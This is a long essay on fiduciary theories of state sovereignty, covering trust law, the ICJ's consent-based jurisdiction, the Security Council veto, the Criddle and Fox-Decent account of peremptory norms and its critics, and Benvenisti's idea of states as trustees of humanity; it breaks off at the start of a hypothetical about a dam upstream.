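# States as fiduciaries: what binds a sovereign when no court stands above it

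## What a fiduciary is, and what changes when no court stands above one

A fiduciary is someone who holds discretionary power over another person's interests and must use it for that person, the beneficiary. Trustees, guardians, company directors and solicitors are examples. Fiduciary theories of sovereignty hold that a state also has its power in trust, for the people subject to it and, in the stronger versions, for humanity as a whole. The comparison is ancient, but the worked-out theory, which lawyers apply to administrative and international law, dates mostly from the last twenty years. Its central difficulty is that a trustee who steals from the trust has to face a court, while a state mostly does not unless it agrees to.

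### A trustee and a child's money

Suppose a woman dies and leaves her savings to her eight-year-old daughter, with the girl's uncle as trustee. The uncle holds legal title to the money, chooses the investments, and decides how much to release for school fees. The girl cannot instruct him or judge whether he is doing the job well. He owes her duties of loyalty and care in how he uses that power.

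Loyalty means that the uncle uses it for the girl and takes nothing for himself. *The Public Trust* (Endicott, 2018) explains this with the legal scholar Peter Birks's ranking of the altruism that private law can demand. The lowest grade is a duty not to harm someone, the next is a duty to improve someone's position, and the highest is a duty to improve it "disinterestedly". Only the highest grade is fiduciary, and the uncle owes it to the girl, whereas a passing driver owes her the lowest.

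The duty of care concerns the quality of his decisions. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016), in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, describe it as a procedure in which the fiduciary identifies the problem and the available options, weighs those options, and reaches a rationale that is reasonable by an objective standard. An uncle who puts the whole sum into a friend's restaurant without reading its accounts has broken this duty even if he gains nothing by it.

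Two strict rules support the duty of loyalty. Under the no-conflict rule, the uncle may not enter a deal in which he has a personal interest unless the beneficiary consents. Under the no-profit rule, he must hand over any unauthorised gain he makes from his position. Good intentions are no defence to breaking either rule. In *Bray v. Ford*, an English case of 1896, a judge accepted that a fiduciary can break the no-conflict rule "with perfect good faith".

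The 1726 case described in judy.legal's *Keech v. Sanford* shows how strict the rules are. A man left a lease of the profits of a market to a trustee for an infant. Before the lease expired, the trustee asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused, because he could not seize goods for unpaid rent on such a lease and a child could not make a binding promise to pay. The trustee then took the new lease for himself. In the judgment, reproduced in Casemine's *Keech v. Sandford*, the Lord Chancellor conceded that it might seem hard to make the trustee "the only person of all mankind" who could not have the lease. He still ordered the trustee to assign it to the child and to account for the profits since the renewal. If trustees could profit when a landlord refused to renew for a child, they would have little reason to press for the renewal.

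The American scholars Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob had argued that a fiduciary must also act from the right motives, and concluded that fiduciary norms do not fit international law. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that private law ignores motive. A trustee who performs with due regard for the beneficiary complies, whether out of solidarity, fear of a lawsuit or hope of heaven. They add that private fiduciaries always act under the law's threat of coercion, so the law could hardly require a loyalty that arises purely from within. Their reply means that no one has to determine a state's motives, but it relies on a threat that states, for the most part, do not face.

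### What the court can do, and what remains without it

The Maine Legislature's *Remedies for breach of trust*, part of the state's version of the Uniform Trust Code (a model statute for American states), lists what that threat includes. A court can forbid a breach before it happens, compel the trustee to perform his duties, and order him to account for what he did with the property. It can cut his fee, suspend or remove him, put a special fiduciary in his place, and make him repay losses. It can also trace and recover money that has gone to somebody else. The court can do all of this without the uncle's agreement. That makes it a superior enforcer, meaning a body above the power-holder that can judge it without its consent and compel it to obey.

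Without a court, the uncle still controls the money and the girl still depends on him. Most people would still call it a betrayal if he used the money to buy himself a car. Relatives can protest, a bank can refuse to deal with him, and the girl may cut ties with him when she grows up. But nobody can make him show his accounts, give a binding ruling on whether he broke his duty, or take the money back, so he decides every disputed point himself.

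English judges have disagreed on whether a trust can exist if no beneficiary can enforce it. *Armitage v. Nurse and Others* (1997) concerned a clause that freed a trustee from liability for any loss not caused by his own actual fraud. The Court of Appeal upheld the clause, but Lord Justice Millett held that a trust has an irreducible core of obligations that the beneficiaries can enforce, and that there is no trust if they have no enforceable rights. Yet English law has long tolerated a few "trusts of imperfect obligation", such as money left for the upkeep of a tomb, which have no beneficiary who could sue.

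A version of this problem arose with public power in *Kinloch v. Secretary of State for India* (1882), which Endicott discusses. The Queen had assigned war booty to the Secretary of State "in trust" for the soldiers of a campaign. The House of Lords held that this did not make him a trustee whom the soldiers could sue. Lord Selborne said that courts administer trusts "in the lower sense" but not trusts "in the higher sense", such as those between the Crown and its officers.

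Endicott puts the duty of governments in the higher class, and uses this as an objection to the fiduciary theory. He argues that fiduciary duties are the kind that courts define and enforce, while most public duties are not. A government also serves a community, whereas a trustee is devoted exclusively to particular people. Police officers trying to stop a murderer, for example, do not owe him a trustee's altruism. The objection bears more on whether the duty should be called fiduciary than on whether it exists, since Endicott accepts that all public power "is held and exercised in trust". He disagrees with Criddle and Fox-Decent about what sort of trust it is, but he too thinks that a real duty can lie outside the reach of courts.

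### Why states are in this position

The nearest thing to a world court is the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, which has fifteen judges and sits in The Hague. According to the ICJ, only states can appear in its contentious cases, and it cannot take up a dispute on its own initiative. The states in a dispute must consent to its jurisdiction, which they can do through a special agreement to submit a particular dispute, a clause in a treaty (more than 300 treaties have one), or a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction toward any other state that has made the same declaration.

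Standing declarations accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice come closest to ordinary jurisdiction, but most states have not made one. Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*, counts seventy-five, including Iceland's, among the 193 members of the United Nations. A state may attach reservations that limit its declaration in time or exclude whole categories of dispute, and it can narrow the terms later, as Canada did in August 2023. This gives a state control over which disputes a court may hear, which an ordinary fiduciary lacks.

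A state that has consented to a court's jurisdiction can still dispute the scope of that consent. Nicaragua has accused Germany of "facilitating genocide" in Gaza through its support for Israel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*, Nicaragua brought the case on the grounds that both states had accepted compulsory jurisdiction and that a clause in the Genocide Convention sends disputes to the Court. Germany's representative still told the judges in September 2026 that they lacked jurisdiction, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026).

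States can still be judged. Criddle and Fox-Decent count some twenty-four permanent international courts, which have together issued over 37,000 judgments. ICJ judgments bind the parties and cannot be appealed, and under article 94 of the United Nations Charter each member undertakes to comply. If a state does not comply, the same article lets the winning state turn to the Security Council, which may decide on measures to give effect to the judgment. But any one of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can defeat a resolution by voting against it (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

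Nicaragua tested this route forty years ago. On 27 June 1986 the Court ruled against the United States over its military and paramilitary activities in and against Nicaragua. On 31 July the Security Council, which has the power to enforce the Court's judgments, voted on a first draft resolution on the conflict. *Vereinte Nationen* (1987), a German journal on the United Nations, records eleven votes for, three abstentions and a veto by the United States. A second draft followed in October. The United Nations' copy of the text notes that American financing of the activities continued and calls for "full and immediate compliance" with the judgment. The United States vetoed that draft too, according to Security Council Report's *S/18428*.

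The veto remains in regular use. In September 2026 China and Russia blocked a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran, and on 30 October, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026), Russia stopped an American draft on Western Sahara that eleven members supported. Since 2022 each veto has triggered a debate in the General Assembly within ten working days. This weakly resembles the order to account, since China used the debate on Iran to give its reasons, but the veto stood. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that the procedure "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action". Mann (2026) argues in *But the Court Is Only a Court* that the resulting condition is intolerable, because all eyes are on international law and at the moment of greatest need "it remains unenforceable".

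### Two puzzles, and an old image of government

Apart from the lack of a court, there is a doubt about whether a sovereign can be subject to law at all. *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti 2015) divides this doubt into two puzzles. The internal puzzle comes from the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus: if the sovereign is "the highest authority", and therefore "not answerable to any other authority", then "how can the sovereign be subject to law?" A people that binds itself by consent can also release itself, and the legal theorist Michel Troper objects that self-limitation is no real limitation. Dyzenhaus and Troper instead argue that a sovereign claims authority as well as superior force, and that a claim to authority already brings legal limits with it.

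Benvenisti's external puzzle is how a state that is independent and answers to nobody can have a duty to respect its neighbours' independence. Part of his reply is historical. New states have had to adopt the existing ground rules to win acceptance from outside, and Israel's Supreme Court once held that independence "directly subjected" the country to international law. This history explains why new states accept the rules, but not yet why a powerful, established state should keep following them.

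The idea of government as a trust is much older than the international courts. Cicero compared government to the office of a trustee, which a person must conduct "for the benefit of those entrusted to one's care". Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist of the early seventeenth century, also borrowed from him the comparison of the world to a theatre, in which sovereigns hold their territory as spectators hold their seats, for the length of the show. In the *Federalist* essays, James Madison called the American federal and state governments "different agents and trustees of the people", an idea that John Locke had brought into English political theory a century earlier. The idea has also been misused. At the Berlin Conference of 1885, the European powers divided up Africa while professing concern for the well-being of its inhabitants. Benvenisti keeps the word "trustee" partly because of this history.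 He argues that trustees are "inherently suspect" and so must show that they serve the beneficiary.

### Existence, complaint and effect

Two terms from international law describe the duties that matter most here. A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, is a rule from which no state may depart, such as the bans on torture and genocide. States can usually set aside a general rule between themselves by treaty, but under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void. An obligation owed to all, or *erga omnes*, is a duty that every state, not only the victim of a breach, has a legal interest in seeing observed. The ICJ gave the standard statement of this idea in the 1970 *Barcelona Traction* case, where its examples included the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery. Many rules, such as the ban on genocide, belong to both categories.

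In 2006 the International Court of Justice ruled that it could not hear the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Rwanda. The judges accepted that the ban on genocide is peremptory, but held that this alone did not give them jurisdiction over a state that had not consented.

Any duty of a state raises three questions: whether the duty exists, whether anyone may complain of its breach, and whether it changes what the state does. The answers can differ. Rwanda had a duty not to commit genocide even though the International Court of Justice could not hear Congo's complaint. The Court did hear Nicaragua's complaint against the United States and ruled in Nicaragua's favor, but American financing of the contras continued. Good conduct alone is weak evidence that a duty has changed what a state does, because a government that never wanted to torture anyone would comply with a ban on torture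 anyway.

The Rohingya case shows all of this. Myanmar is a party to the Genocide Convention, so its duty was never in serious doubt. The Gambia, which had suffered no injury itself, brought the complaint, and the ICJ accepted in 2022 that it could. The Court has since decided that Myanmar committed genocide. In late November 2026, in *The World Must Act to Deliver on the "World Court's" Rohingya Ruling*, Tun Khin, a Rohingya refugee who had been in the courtroom, called on other governments to enforce the decision. Myanmar has refused to accept the ruling, according to The Jerusalem Post's *France seeks UN Security Council meeting over Myanmar rejection of ICJ ruling*. France said it would seek action in the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto it.

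## How the theory derives duties from the holding of state power

Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent, law professors at William & Mary and McGill, have built the most detailed fiduciary theory of the state. They try to show that duties come with public power itself, so that a state has them whether or not it agreed to them and whether or not any court can hear a complaint. Fox-Decent's book *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011) sets out the domestic side of the theory. Their joint article *A Fiduciary Theory of Jus Cogens* (2009) explains peremptory norms, and their book *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016) extends the theory to much of international law. Their article *The Internal Morality of International Law* (2018) briefly restates the theory and answers critics from a later symposium at McGill.

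### From two farmers to a state

Suppose two farmers disagree about where the boundary between their fields runs. One has measured the land, is honest, and is right. She still has no authority to move the fence and make her neighbour accept it, because he is her equal and her judgment does not outrank his. Fox-Decent and Criddle call this the prohibition on unilateralism, which means that no party may dictate terms to another of equal standing. They ground it in two ways. For Immanuel Kant, everyone has an innate right to equal freedom, and subjection to another person's will infringes it even if that person is reasonable and means well. A follower of Thomas Hobbes needs to show only that, if the farmer could impose the boundary, she would hold a legal privilege that her neighbour lacks.

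The prohibition covers two wrongs. Instrumentalization means treating a person as a mere means to somebody else's ends. Domination means holding arbitrary power over a person, even without using it, so a master who never gives his slave an order still dominates him.

The farmers can escape this problem only if a public authority with lawmakers, courts and officials settles the boundary for both of them. But a state can use and dominate people on a scale that no farmer could. On this theory, international law addresses this new risk by authorising states to govern on the condition that they use their powers in the name of, or on behalf of, every person subject to them. Human rights law, the law of armed conflict and the rules on emergencies specify what this condition requires.

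States are also equals, so the same prohibition explains why no state may seize its neighbour's territory or run its internal affairs. In *Mandatory Cooperation Under International Law* (2026), Criddle and Fox-Decent go further and argue that states must cooperate on matters of international concern even if no treaty requires it.

This explains why people need a state and why they should be wary of it, but not why the state owes them anything in law. For that, the theory relies on Kant's account of parents, which Criddle and Fox-Decent (2009) summarise in *YJIL Symposium*. Parents bring a child into the world without asking her, and she cannot survive without support. Because they alone created her dependence, and she is a person with rights of her own, she can hold them to a duty to provide for her that does not depend on anyone's consent.

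Fox-Decent and Criddle, in *Interest-Balancing vs. Fiduciary Duty* (2012), generalise from the family. They require that a fiduciary hold discretionary power over another's interests, for limited purposes and inside a lawful institution, and that the beneficiary be unable to exercise that power herself. A family or a company counts as such an institution, but a kidnapping ring does not. The state meets these conditions. Private people have no right to legislate, judge or police, so even a voter in a democracy is vulnerable to those who do. The state therefore takes on a fiduciary duty when it assumes these powers, and owes it to citizens and noncitizens alike.

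Much depends on the word "lawful". Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that a relationship this unequal can be a *legal* relationship only if the stronger party cannot set its terms alone. A junta that claims a right to obedience has accepted that the relationship is legal, so it must accept the limits. If it claims only to have the guns, it can reject those limits without contradicting itself, but on the theory it then has no authority and stands to the population as kidnappers stand to their hostages. Few governments say they rule by force alone. Nearly all pass laws, hold trials and claim a right to obedience, so the argument applies to almost every actual state, though it depends on that claim.

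### A rule that gives power

Some legal rules forbid things, and others enable people to do things. In England, for example, a will needs two witnesses. A man who signs his will without them commits no offence, but the will does not transfer his house.

International law has a well-known enabling rule in *pacta sunt servanda*, the principle that agreements bind. Two governments can sign any paper they like, and this rule turns the paper into a treaty. Fox-Decent and Criddle argue that there is a similar rule about government, which they call the fiduciary principle. It turns the bare fact that some organisation controls a territory into legal authority to govern the people there, on condition that it governs on their behalf. (How far this matches the way states actually recognise each other is a later question.)

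The comparison with treaties shows how the theory differs from an ordinary list of things that states must not do. Under a separate prohibition, a state that enslaved people would be misusing its authority. The theory instead makes the duty a condition of the authority, so the state never had authority to enslave anyone, just as the man whose will was unwitnessed never made a will.

Fox-Decent and Criddle say they reached the fiduciary principle by inference to the best explanation. They look at the rules that states and courts already accept, ask which principle would best account for them, and adjust the principle and their reading of the rules until the two fit. They do not say that the principle explains all of international law. No treaty contains it, and no conference adopted it. Because the theory has to match existing rules, it is easier to test than a purely moral argument.

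### Cigarette packets, torture and a foreign detainee

The fiduciary principle yields a test called the fiduciary criterion of legitimacy. A public act passes if one can understand it as done in the name or on behalf of everyone subject to it. The people affected need not agree to the act or benefit from it on balance. A thief may hate his sentence, but the government can tell him that the law against theft protects his property too.

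Health warnings on cigarette packets limit freedom of expression, because they make companies print something they would rather leave out. Fox-Decent and Criddle judge such policies by three principles, and they think the warnings pass. The limit is modest, and the government can state its reason in public. Integrity rules out corruption, so the warnings would fail if a minister had ordered them to ruin a competitor of his brother's firm. Formal moral equality requires like cases to be treated alike, so the warnings must apply to every tobacco company. Solicitude requires due regard for people's legitimate interests, and the warnings still let the companies sell their product.

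Under this theory, torture violates a state's fiduciary duty no matter what procedure the state follows. Gowder's *Institutions and Instrumentalization in International Law* (2018) quotes a passage of *Fiduciaries of Humanity* in which Criddle and Fox-Decent define torture as inflicting suffering to break a person's will and so force him to serve an end he does not share. A government can claim to torture a prisoner on behalf of the public, but not on behalf of the prisoner, who is also subject to its power.

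This reasoning faced a hard test when German police threatened a kidnapper, Magnus Gäfgen, with torture to make him reveal where he was holding a child they hoped to save. He had already killed the child. The American judge Richard Posner has argued that officials must weigh liberty against safety, and that torture can be necessary in extreme situations. On that view, the threat looks easy to defend. But the European Court of Human Rights held in 2010 that the threat alone breached the ban on torture and inhuman treatment, which allows no balancing of interests whatever the prisoner has done. For Fox-Decent and Criddle, Posner's balancing leaves out the fact that the state holds its power in trust for the kidnapper too. The ruling shows that courts do treat this ban as absolute, but not that breaches are severely punished. A German court gave the officers only light suspended fines, and the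 deputy police chief who had ordered the threats was later promoted.

The third case is a foreign terror suspect whom a state captures and holds abroad. He is not a citizen and has never lived under the state's laws, but he is now subject to its power, so the criterion covers him. Detention itself can meet the criterion, because a rule that lets a state hold dangerous people after a fair hearing also protects people it has detained by mistake, and the suspect may be one of them. If the state denies him humane treatment and due process, it can no longer credibly claim to act on his behalf, and Fox-Decent and Criddle conclude that it undermines its own claim to authority to detain him. The state can claim to act on a foreigner's behalf only if it is a fiduciary of humanity as well as of its own people, which the next section discusses.

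Gowder offers a harder case for the theory than these three, in which a judge jails a witness until she agrees to testify. The judge makes her suffer to get her to serve an official end she rejects, which is close to the definition of torture, yet hardly anyone would call it that. Criddle and Fox-Decent could answer that jail does not break her will. Gowder replies that they would then need to explain what breaking a will is and why it is specially wrong, though they had promised a theory without such deep assumptions. He would rather base the ban on institutional grounds, because a state that tortures must keep torturers on its staff, and such a state is unlikely to respect people for long. That is a good additional reason, but a weaker one, since it would not apply to a government that could torture once and then disband the team.

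The theory is harder to apply to war and terrorism. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the military shoot down hijacked airliners. Fox-Decent and Criddle defend the ruling on the ground that the state would be using the passengers as mere means. This is doubtful, because shooting down the plane would work just as well if it carried no passengers. A better reason is that the state could not claim to be acting on the passengers' behalf. But Fox-Decent and Criddle also accept some humanitarian interventions, and these too kill innocent people. When Gowder raised this problem, Fox-Decent answered that a state could plausibly be acting even on behalf of the people such an intervention harms. He said this was not true of the firebombing of Dresden.

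The two positions are hard to reconcile. People asked in advance, before anyone knows who will be on the plane or under the bombs, might all accept both the intervention and the shoot-down law, but at the moment of firing neither is acceptable to everyone. The criterion includes no rule about when to ask. It gives firm answers on torture and cigarette packets because most people already agree about them, but much less firm ones where a government must choose between lives.

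### Which rules are peremptory

A theory of peremptory norms should distinguish rights that can give way from those that cannot. Under the test Criddle and Fox-Decent proposed in 2009, a norm must have the form of a proper legal rule (general, public, clear and so on) and satisfy integrity, formal moral equality and solicitude. Most human rights meet these requirements. To be peremptory, a norm must also be indispensable either to everyone's basic and equal security or to the rule of law.

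Under this theory, the prohibition of slavery is peremptory. The state holds its authority on behalf of each person equally, so each person must be able to hold rights. Because a slave cannot hold rights, a state that supports slavery contradicts the basis of its authority. Freedom of expression, movement and assembly are not protected by peremptory rules, since according to Fox-Decent and Criddle a state may restrict them in an emergency if it does so even-handedly and only as far as is strictly necessary to keep everyone secure and equally free. The later criterion gives the same division more simply, making a rule peremptory if no breach of it could ever count as an act on behalf of the person who suffers it.

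We can check the result against a list from outside the theory. In 2022 the International Law Commission, the United Nations' expert body for developing international law, named eight peremptory norms, which the blog post *Above Every Treaty* sets out. They are the bans on aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture, plus the basic rules of humanitarian law and the right to self-determination. The Commission did not mean the list to be complete.

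The theory easily explains why the prohibitions on genocide, slavery, torture and apartheid are peremptory, but aggression is harder. Orakhelashvili (2009), in *YJIL Symposium*, objected that a duty between a state and its own people cannot explain why the ban on using force against other *states* is peremptory, although the International Court of Justice had treated it as such in the Nicaragua case. This is a strong objection to the 2009 version. The 2018 restatement copes better because it starts from the prohibition on unilateralism, and an invasion is a very clear case of one equal dictating to another. However, the fiduciary relationship alone then no longer explains every peremptory norm.

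Criddle and Fox-Decent hold that the ban on corruption is peremptory, since an official who loots the treasury is plainly not acting for the people. The Commission's eight norms do not include this ban. Criddle and Fox-Decent leave out piracy because a peremptory norm, in their sense, has to limit states, and pirates act for private ends from private ships.

The theory fits most of the list, but this is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because almost any decent moral theory would condemn genocide and slavery. The fiduciary theory makes a distinctive prediction about corruption, and the law does not clearly match that prediction.

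### Why a command can be void

To explain what happens to an order that fails the test, Fox-Decent and Criddle turn to Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher who argued in *The Morality of Law* that law has an "internal morality". A ruler who wants to govern by rules must make them general, public, prospective, intelligible, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must apply them as announced. These eight requirements are partly practical, since nobody can follow a secret rule, but they are also moral. Fuller saw a kind of reciprocity between government and citizen, and thought that if the government broke it completely, the citizen would no longer have any ground for a duty to obey.

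Fox-Decent and Criddle add two principles of their own to Fuller's eight. People have no rational ground to believe they must obey a directive that authorises their own enslavement or torture, even if the government has drafted it clearly and published it. Such a directive imposes no duty on the victim and gives the official no power. It is void from the start, like a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm.

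Treating a secret law and an order to report for forced labour as the same kind of wrong is a bigger step than the theory suggests. A person cannot follow a secret law, because it gives him no guidance. He can follow a clear order to report for forced labour, as many people have, but the order gives him no acceptable reason to do so. The comparison therefore depends on the view that law must offer reasons as well as guidance. Fuller's respect for people as rational agents gives that view some support, but his eight requirements do not establish it by themselves.

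Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope, international lawyers who also build on Fuller, stay closer to him. As Fox-Decent and Criddle describe their view, a norm is law if it rests on shared understandings, meets Fuller's requirements, and guides how officials apply it. Because so many states torture, Brunnée and Toope concluded that the ban on torture is not legally binding. They said this conclusion made them uncomfortable but that they still thought it correct.

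Fox-Decent and Criddle answer that Brunnée and Toope have asked the wrong question. Human rights exist for people and not for states, so one should ask whether widespread torture gives a prisoner any reason to submit to it. It obviously does not, but this shows only that the prisoner owes the state no obedience. Brunnée and Toope were discussing a separate question, whether the state is breaking an international rule.

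The better reply is that every state accepts the ban on torture as peremptory, including those that have tortured. A government that tortures in secret and denies it in public treats the ban as a rule it has broken. Brunnée and Toope have reason to give this weight, because they count shared understandings as part of what makes law. Their view also implies that a duty would cease to exist if enough states broke it often enough, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to bind the powerful.

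### Is this natural law?

Most international lawyers are positivists, who hold that the law's content comes only from recognised sources, mainly treaties and the settled practice of states, whether or not that content is good. Natural lawyers think that reason and morality also supply part of it. Ohlin's *In Praise of Jus Cogens' Conceptual Incoherence* (2018) argues that the fiduciary theory belongs at least partly with the natural lawyers, and that its authors should say so.

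Ohlin shows what is at stake with *The Antelope*, an 1825 United States Supreme Court case about a captured slave ship carrying 280 Africans. Chief Justice Marshall accepted that the slave trade was contrary to the law of nature, but held that it did not violate the law of nations because several nations still practised it. Peremptory norms exist to prevent that sort of result, and Ohlin argues that positivist sources cannot explain them. Treaties cannot explain them because these norms override treaties. Custom cannot explain them either, because states can reverse a custom by changing their practice, but genocide would remain unlawful even if many states committed it. The criteria that Criddle and Fox-Decent use come from reasoning about what sovereignty involves, which is not a positive source either.

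Criddle and Fox-Decent tried to keep their distance from natural law. In *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* (2009), they denied that human rights exist in the abstract as timeless natural rights, and derived them from the state's assumption of power. In their 2018 reply to Ohlin, they took no side between positivism and anti-positivism. They argued that an anti-positivist can use the fiduciary criterion to test whether some norms are valid law, and a moderate positivist can use it to test whether valid norms are good.

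This reply does not work, at least for the part of the theory that matters most here. If the criterion measures only merit, an order to torture may be a very bad law, but the criterion does not make it void. The criterion can make the order void only if it is a test of validity, and in that case Ohlin is right that this is a natural law theory. That need not count against it. Ohlin himself thinks that natural law gives the best account of peremptory norms. He adds that lawyers would probably have rejected the category if anyone had explained this to them in the 1940s, and he calls the category's supposed positivism a "noble lie".

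A positivist can reach the same result for the familiar cases on different grounds. Orakhelashvili points out that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a peremptory norm as one that the international community as a whole accepts as such, and that courts look for this acceptance in widely shared treaties and declarations without counting the practice of each state. On this view, the ban on torture is peremptory because the community accepts it as peremptory. The fiduciary theory is then one explanation of why the community was right, and the ban would still hold if the theory were wrong. The ban on corruption would not be peremptory until the community accepted it as such.

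### What private law adds

Seth Davis, a law professor at Berkeley, doubts that calling the state a fiduciary settles very much. In *The Private Law State* (Davis, 2018), he argues that those who borrow from private law must choose between detailed rules that fit states badly and general concepts that are too open to decide anything.

His examples are effective. Criddle and Fox-Decent say that states have a positive duty to provide education, but leading courts in England and Australia have held that fiduciaries, as such, have no positive duties. They say that states owe duties to foreigners, but company directors generally owe fiduciary duties only to shareholders. Their account of torture comes from Kant and Hobbes and uses no rule of fiduciary law. They could have based their view of corruption on the rules against self-dealing but did not, and those rules vary from one kind of fiduciary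 to another. Private law also includes owners, who may use their power for their own purposes, so someone who thinks that a state owns its territory can find as much support there as someone who thinks that the state holds it in trust.

Fox-Decent and Criddle answer that they never claimed to apply private law to states or to draw conclusions from the concept of a fiduciary alone. They interpret fiduciary relationships in terms of non-domination and non-instrumentalization, and argue that international law addresses the same concerns. This clears them of the charge of careless borrowing, but it also concedes most of what Davis wanted, because the theory now depends on those moral principles. A reader who rejects them has no reason to accept the theory just because trust law is long established and respected.

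Davis also sees no reason to assume that a private-law duty keeps the same content where the remedies are different, since private law developed its duties together with its remedies and its rules about who can sue. This objection deserves more attention than it has had, and the reply about shared moral concerns does not answer it. The strict rules of *Keech v. Sandford* made sense because a judge could order the trustee to hand over the lease. An equally strict rule with no judge to enforce it might need a different form, perhaps one that outsiders can check more easily.

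Davis also worries that the theory ratifies the existing system of states. Colonial powers claimed authority over Indigenous lands as trustees and used that claim to deny Indigenous Peoples their property and self-government. Many of these peoples want to make their own laws, which is different from having a state act faithfully on their behalf. Fox-Decent and Criddle respond that they do not presuppose that existing borders are legitimate or that states are the only legitimate political communities. They also accept that good conduct today may not be enough if a state got its authority by conquest or colonial annexation, because taking authority that way violated the prohibition on unilateralism.

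That is a real answer from within the theory, but it has awkward consequences. Many states have a conquest somewhere in their history, and if it still counts against them, very few can be sure of their title. If it eventually stops counting, a colonial government can earn legitimacy by ruling well for long enough, which is the result Davis objected to. The criterion concerns how a state uses its power and gives little guidance on who should have it. Gowder draws a similar consequence for secession. On this theory, a minority whose state treats it properly has no claim to secede unless it can build a state that would also do its duty. He notes that Spain could therefore have rightful authority over Catalan separatists even if nobody would say they had consented to it.

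### Loyalty to people who want different things

A trustee with one beneficiary knows whom to be loyal to, but a state has millions of beneficiaries whose interests conflict. A new airport helps travellers and disturbs the sleep of people nearby, and a pension rise comes out of somebody's wages. Davis asks whether a member of the American Congress is supposed to serve the voters who elected her, everyone in her district, or the whole people.

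In *The false promise of fiduciary government*, Davis discusses *United States v. Jicarilla Apache Nation*, which concerned money that the federal government held in trust for the tribe. The tribe suspected mismanagement and asked for the government's legal advice about the funds. An ordinary trustee may have to disclose such advice to the beneficiary. Even though the government held the tribe's money, the Supreme Court did not treat it as an ordinary trustee. It let the government keep the advice confidential because the government represents many competing public interests.

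In criminal law, federal prosecutors similarly used an "honest services" statute to charge state politicians with disloyalty to the public. An appeals court held that a governor of Maryland could be liable for promoting a law that enriched his friends in the racetrack business, without proof that they had bribed him. After years of criticism, the Supreme Court limited the offence to bribes and kickbacks. Davis takes these episodes as evidence that broad fiduciary duties work badly in government. They show at least that judges find self-dealing much easier to identify than a failure of loyalty to everyone.

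Criddle and Fox-Decent can reply that their principles of formal moral equality and solicitude already describe loyalty to many people. The state must be even-handed and give due regard to each person's legitimate interests. Private law supports this reply. Davis himself notes in *The Private Law State* that many fiduciaries act for several people whose interests diverge, and that their duty of loyalty then becomes a duty of due regard. For example, a trustee for three sisters can pay for the youngest to go to school without being disloyal to the eldest.

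The reply makes the duty less demanding, and so defeats the claim that loyalty to many is impossible. A state breaks a duty of due regard if it enslaves a minority or lets ministers pocket the taxes, but almost any budget satisfies the duty, and two governments could spend the same money in opposite ways and both comply. If the eldest sister thinks the trustee has stopped choosing fairly and is playing favourites, she can take him to court. People who suspect the same of a state may also have courts to go to, but those courts belong to the state they are complaining about.

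## What states owe to people outside their borders

Unlike a captured terror suspect, most foreigners are never in the state's custody. The state does not arrest, tax or judge them, but its decisions can dry up their rivers or flood their coasts. The fiduciary criterion, which asks whether an act can be understood as done on behalf of everyone subject to it, does not obviously cover them. Eyal Benvenisti, an international lawyer at Tel Aviv University, tries to fill this gap by treating every state as a trustee of humanity. Criddle and Fox-Decent take a similar view, treating states as joint stewards of the earth's surface.

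### An apartment in a high-rise

Benvenisti's *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013) compares sovereignty in the past to owning a large estate, cut off from its neighbours by rivers or deserts, and sovereignty today to owning a small apartment in a packed high-rise with two hundred families, none of whom can move out. A state's decisions affect foreigners who have no vote in them and whose own government may be unable to speak for them.

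Benvenisti, in *AJIL Symposium*, an online discussion of the article, gives three grounds for thinking that a state owes something to people outside its borders. The first is self-determination. Peoples govern themselves so that they can control their own lives, but voting at home does not give them that control if another country's decisions shape their lives. The second is equal moral worth, which means that a government must be able to justify treating foreigners differently from citizens. The third is that the earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps others off part of it owes them an explanation. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel had already written that the earth "belongs to mankind in general", and Kant held that nobody originally had more right than anyone else to be in a particular place.

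Benvenisti draws only minimal duties from common ownership of the earth, though the idea could support very large claims, such as a global tax on land. A state must take foreigners' interests into account when it makes and carries out policy, give a voice to those its policies affect, and accommodate their interests where it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe it may have to accept some loss. These duties apply to legislatures and courts as well as ministers, and a state may still put its own citizens first. Benvenisti goes no further because he does not want to impose global burdens on states before they have some way of sharing them.

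States owe these duties whether or not other states reciprocate, because the claim belongs to the foreigner whom the policy affects, and she does not lose it when her government behaves badly. A neighbour's refusal to reciprocate may still be one consideration in a particular decision.

The duties also do not license intervention. Benvenisti contrasts them with the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that outsiders may have to step in when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. His theory gives foreigners a say in the state's decisions without giving the state a say in theirs. Luban (2018), in *R2H and the Prospects For Peace*, defends a similar "responsibility to humanity" and thinks that people who fear it is a Trojan horse for the powerful misunderstand what it requires. He may be right about the theory, but a powerful state can still misuse the word "humanity",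 as colonial powers misused "trustee".

### A dam upstream

Suppose a country called Upland plans a hydroelectric dam on a river that flows into Lowland, where farmers use it to water their crops. No treaty covers the river, and Lowland is too weak to retaliate. Upland can fill the reservoir in one dry season, which would ruin a harvest downstream, or fill it over several rainy seasons.

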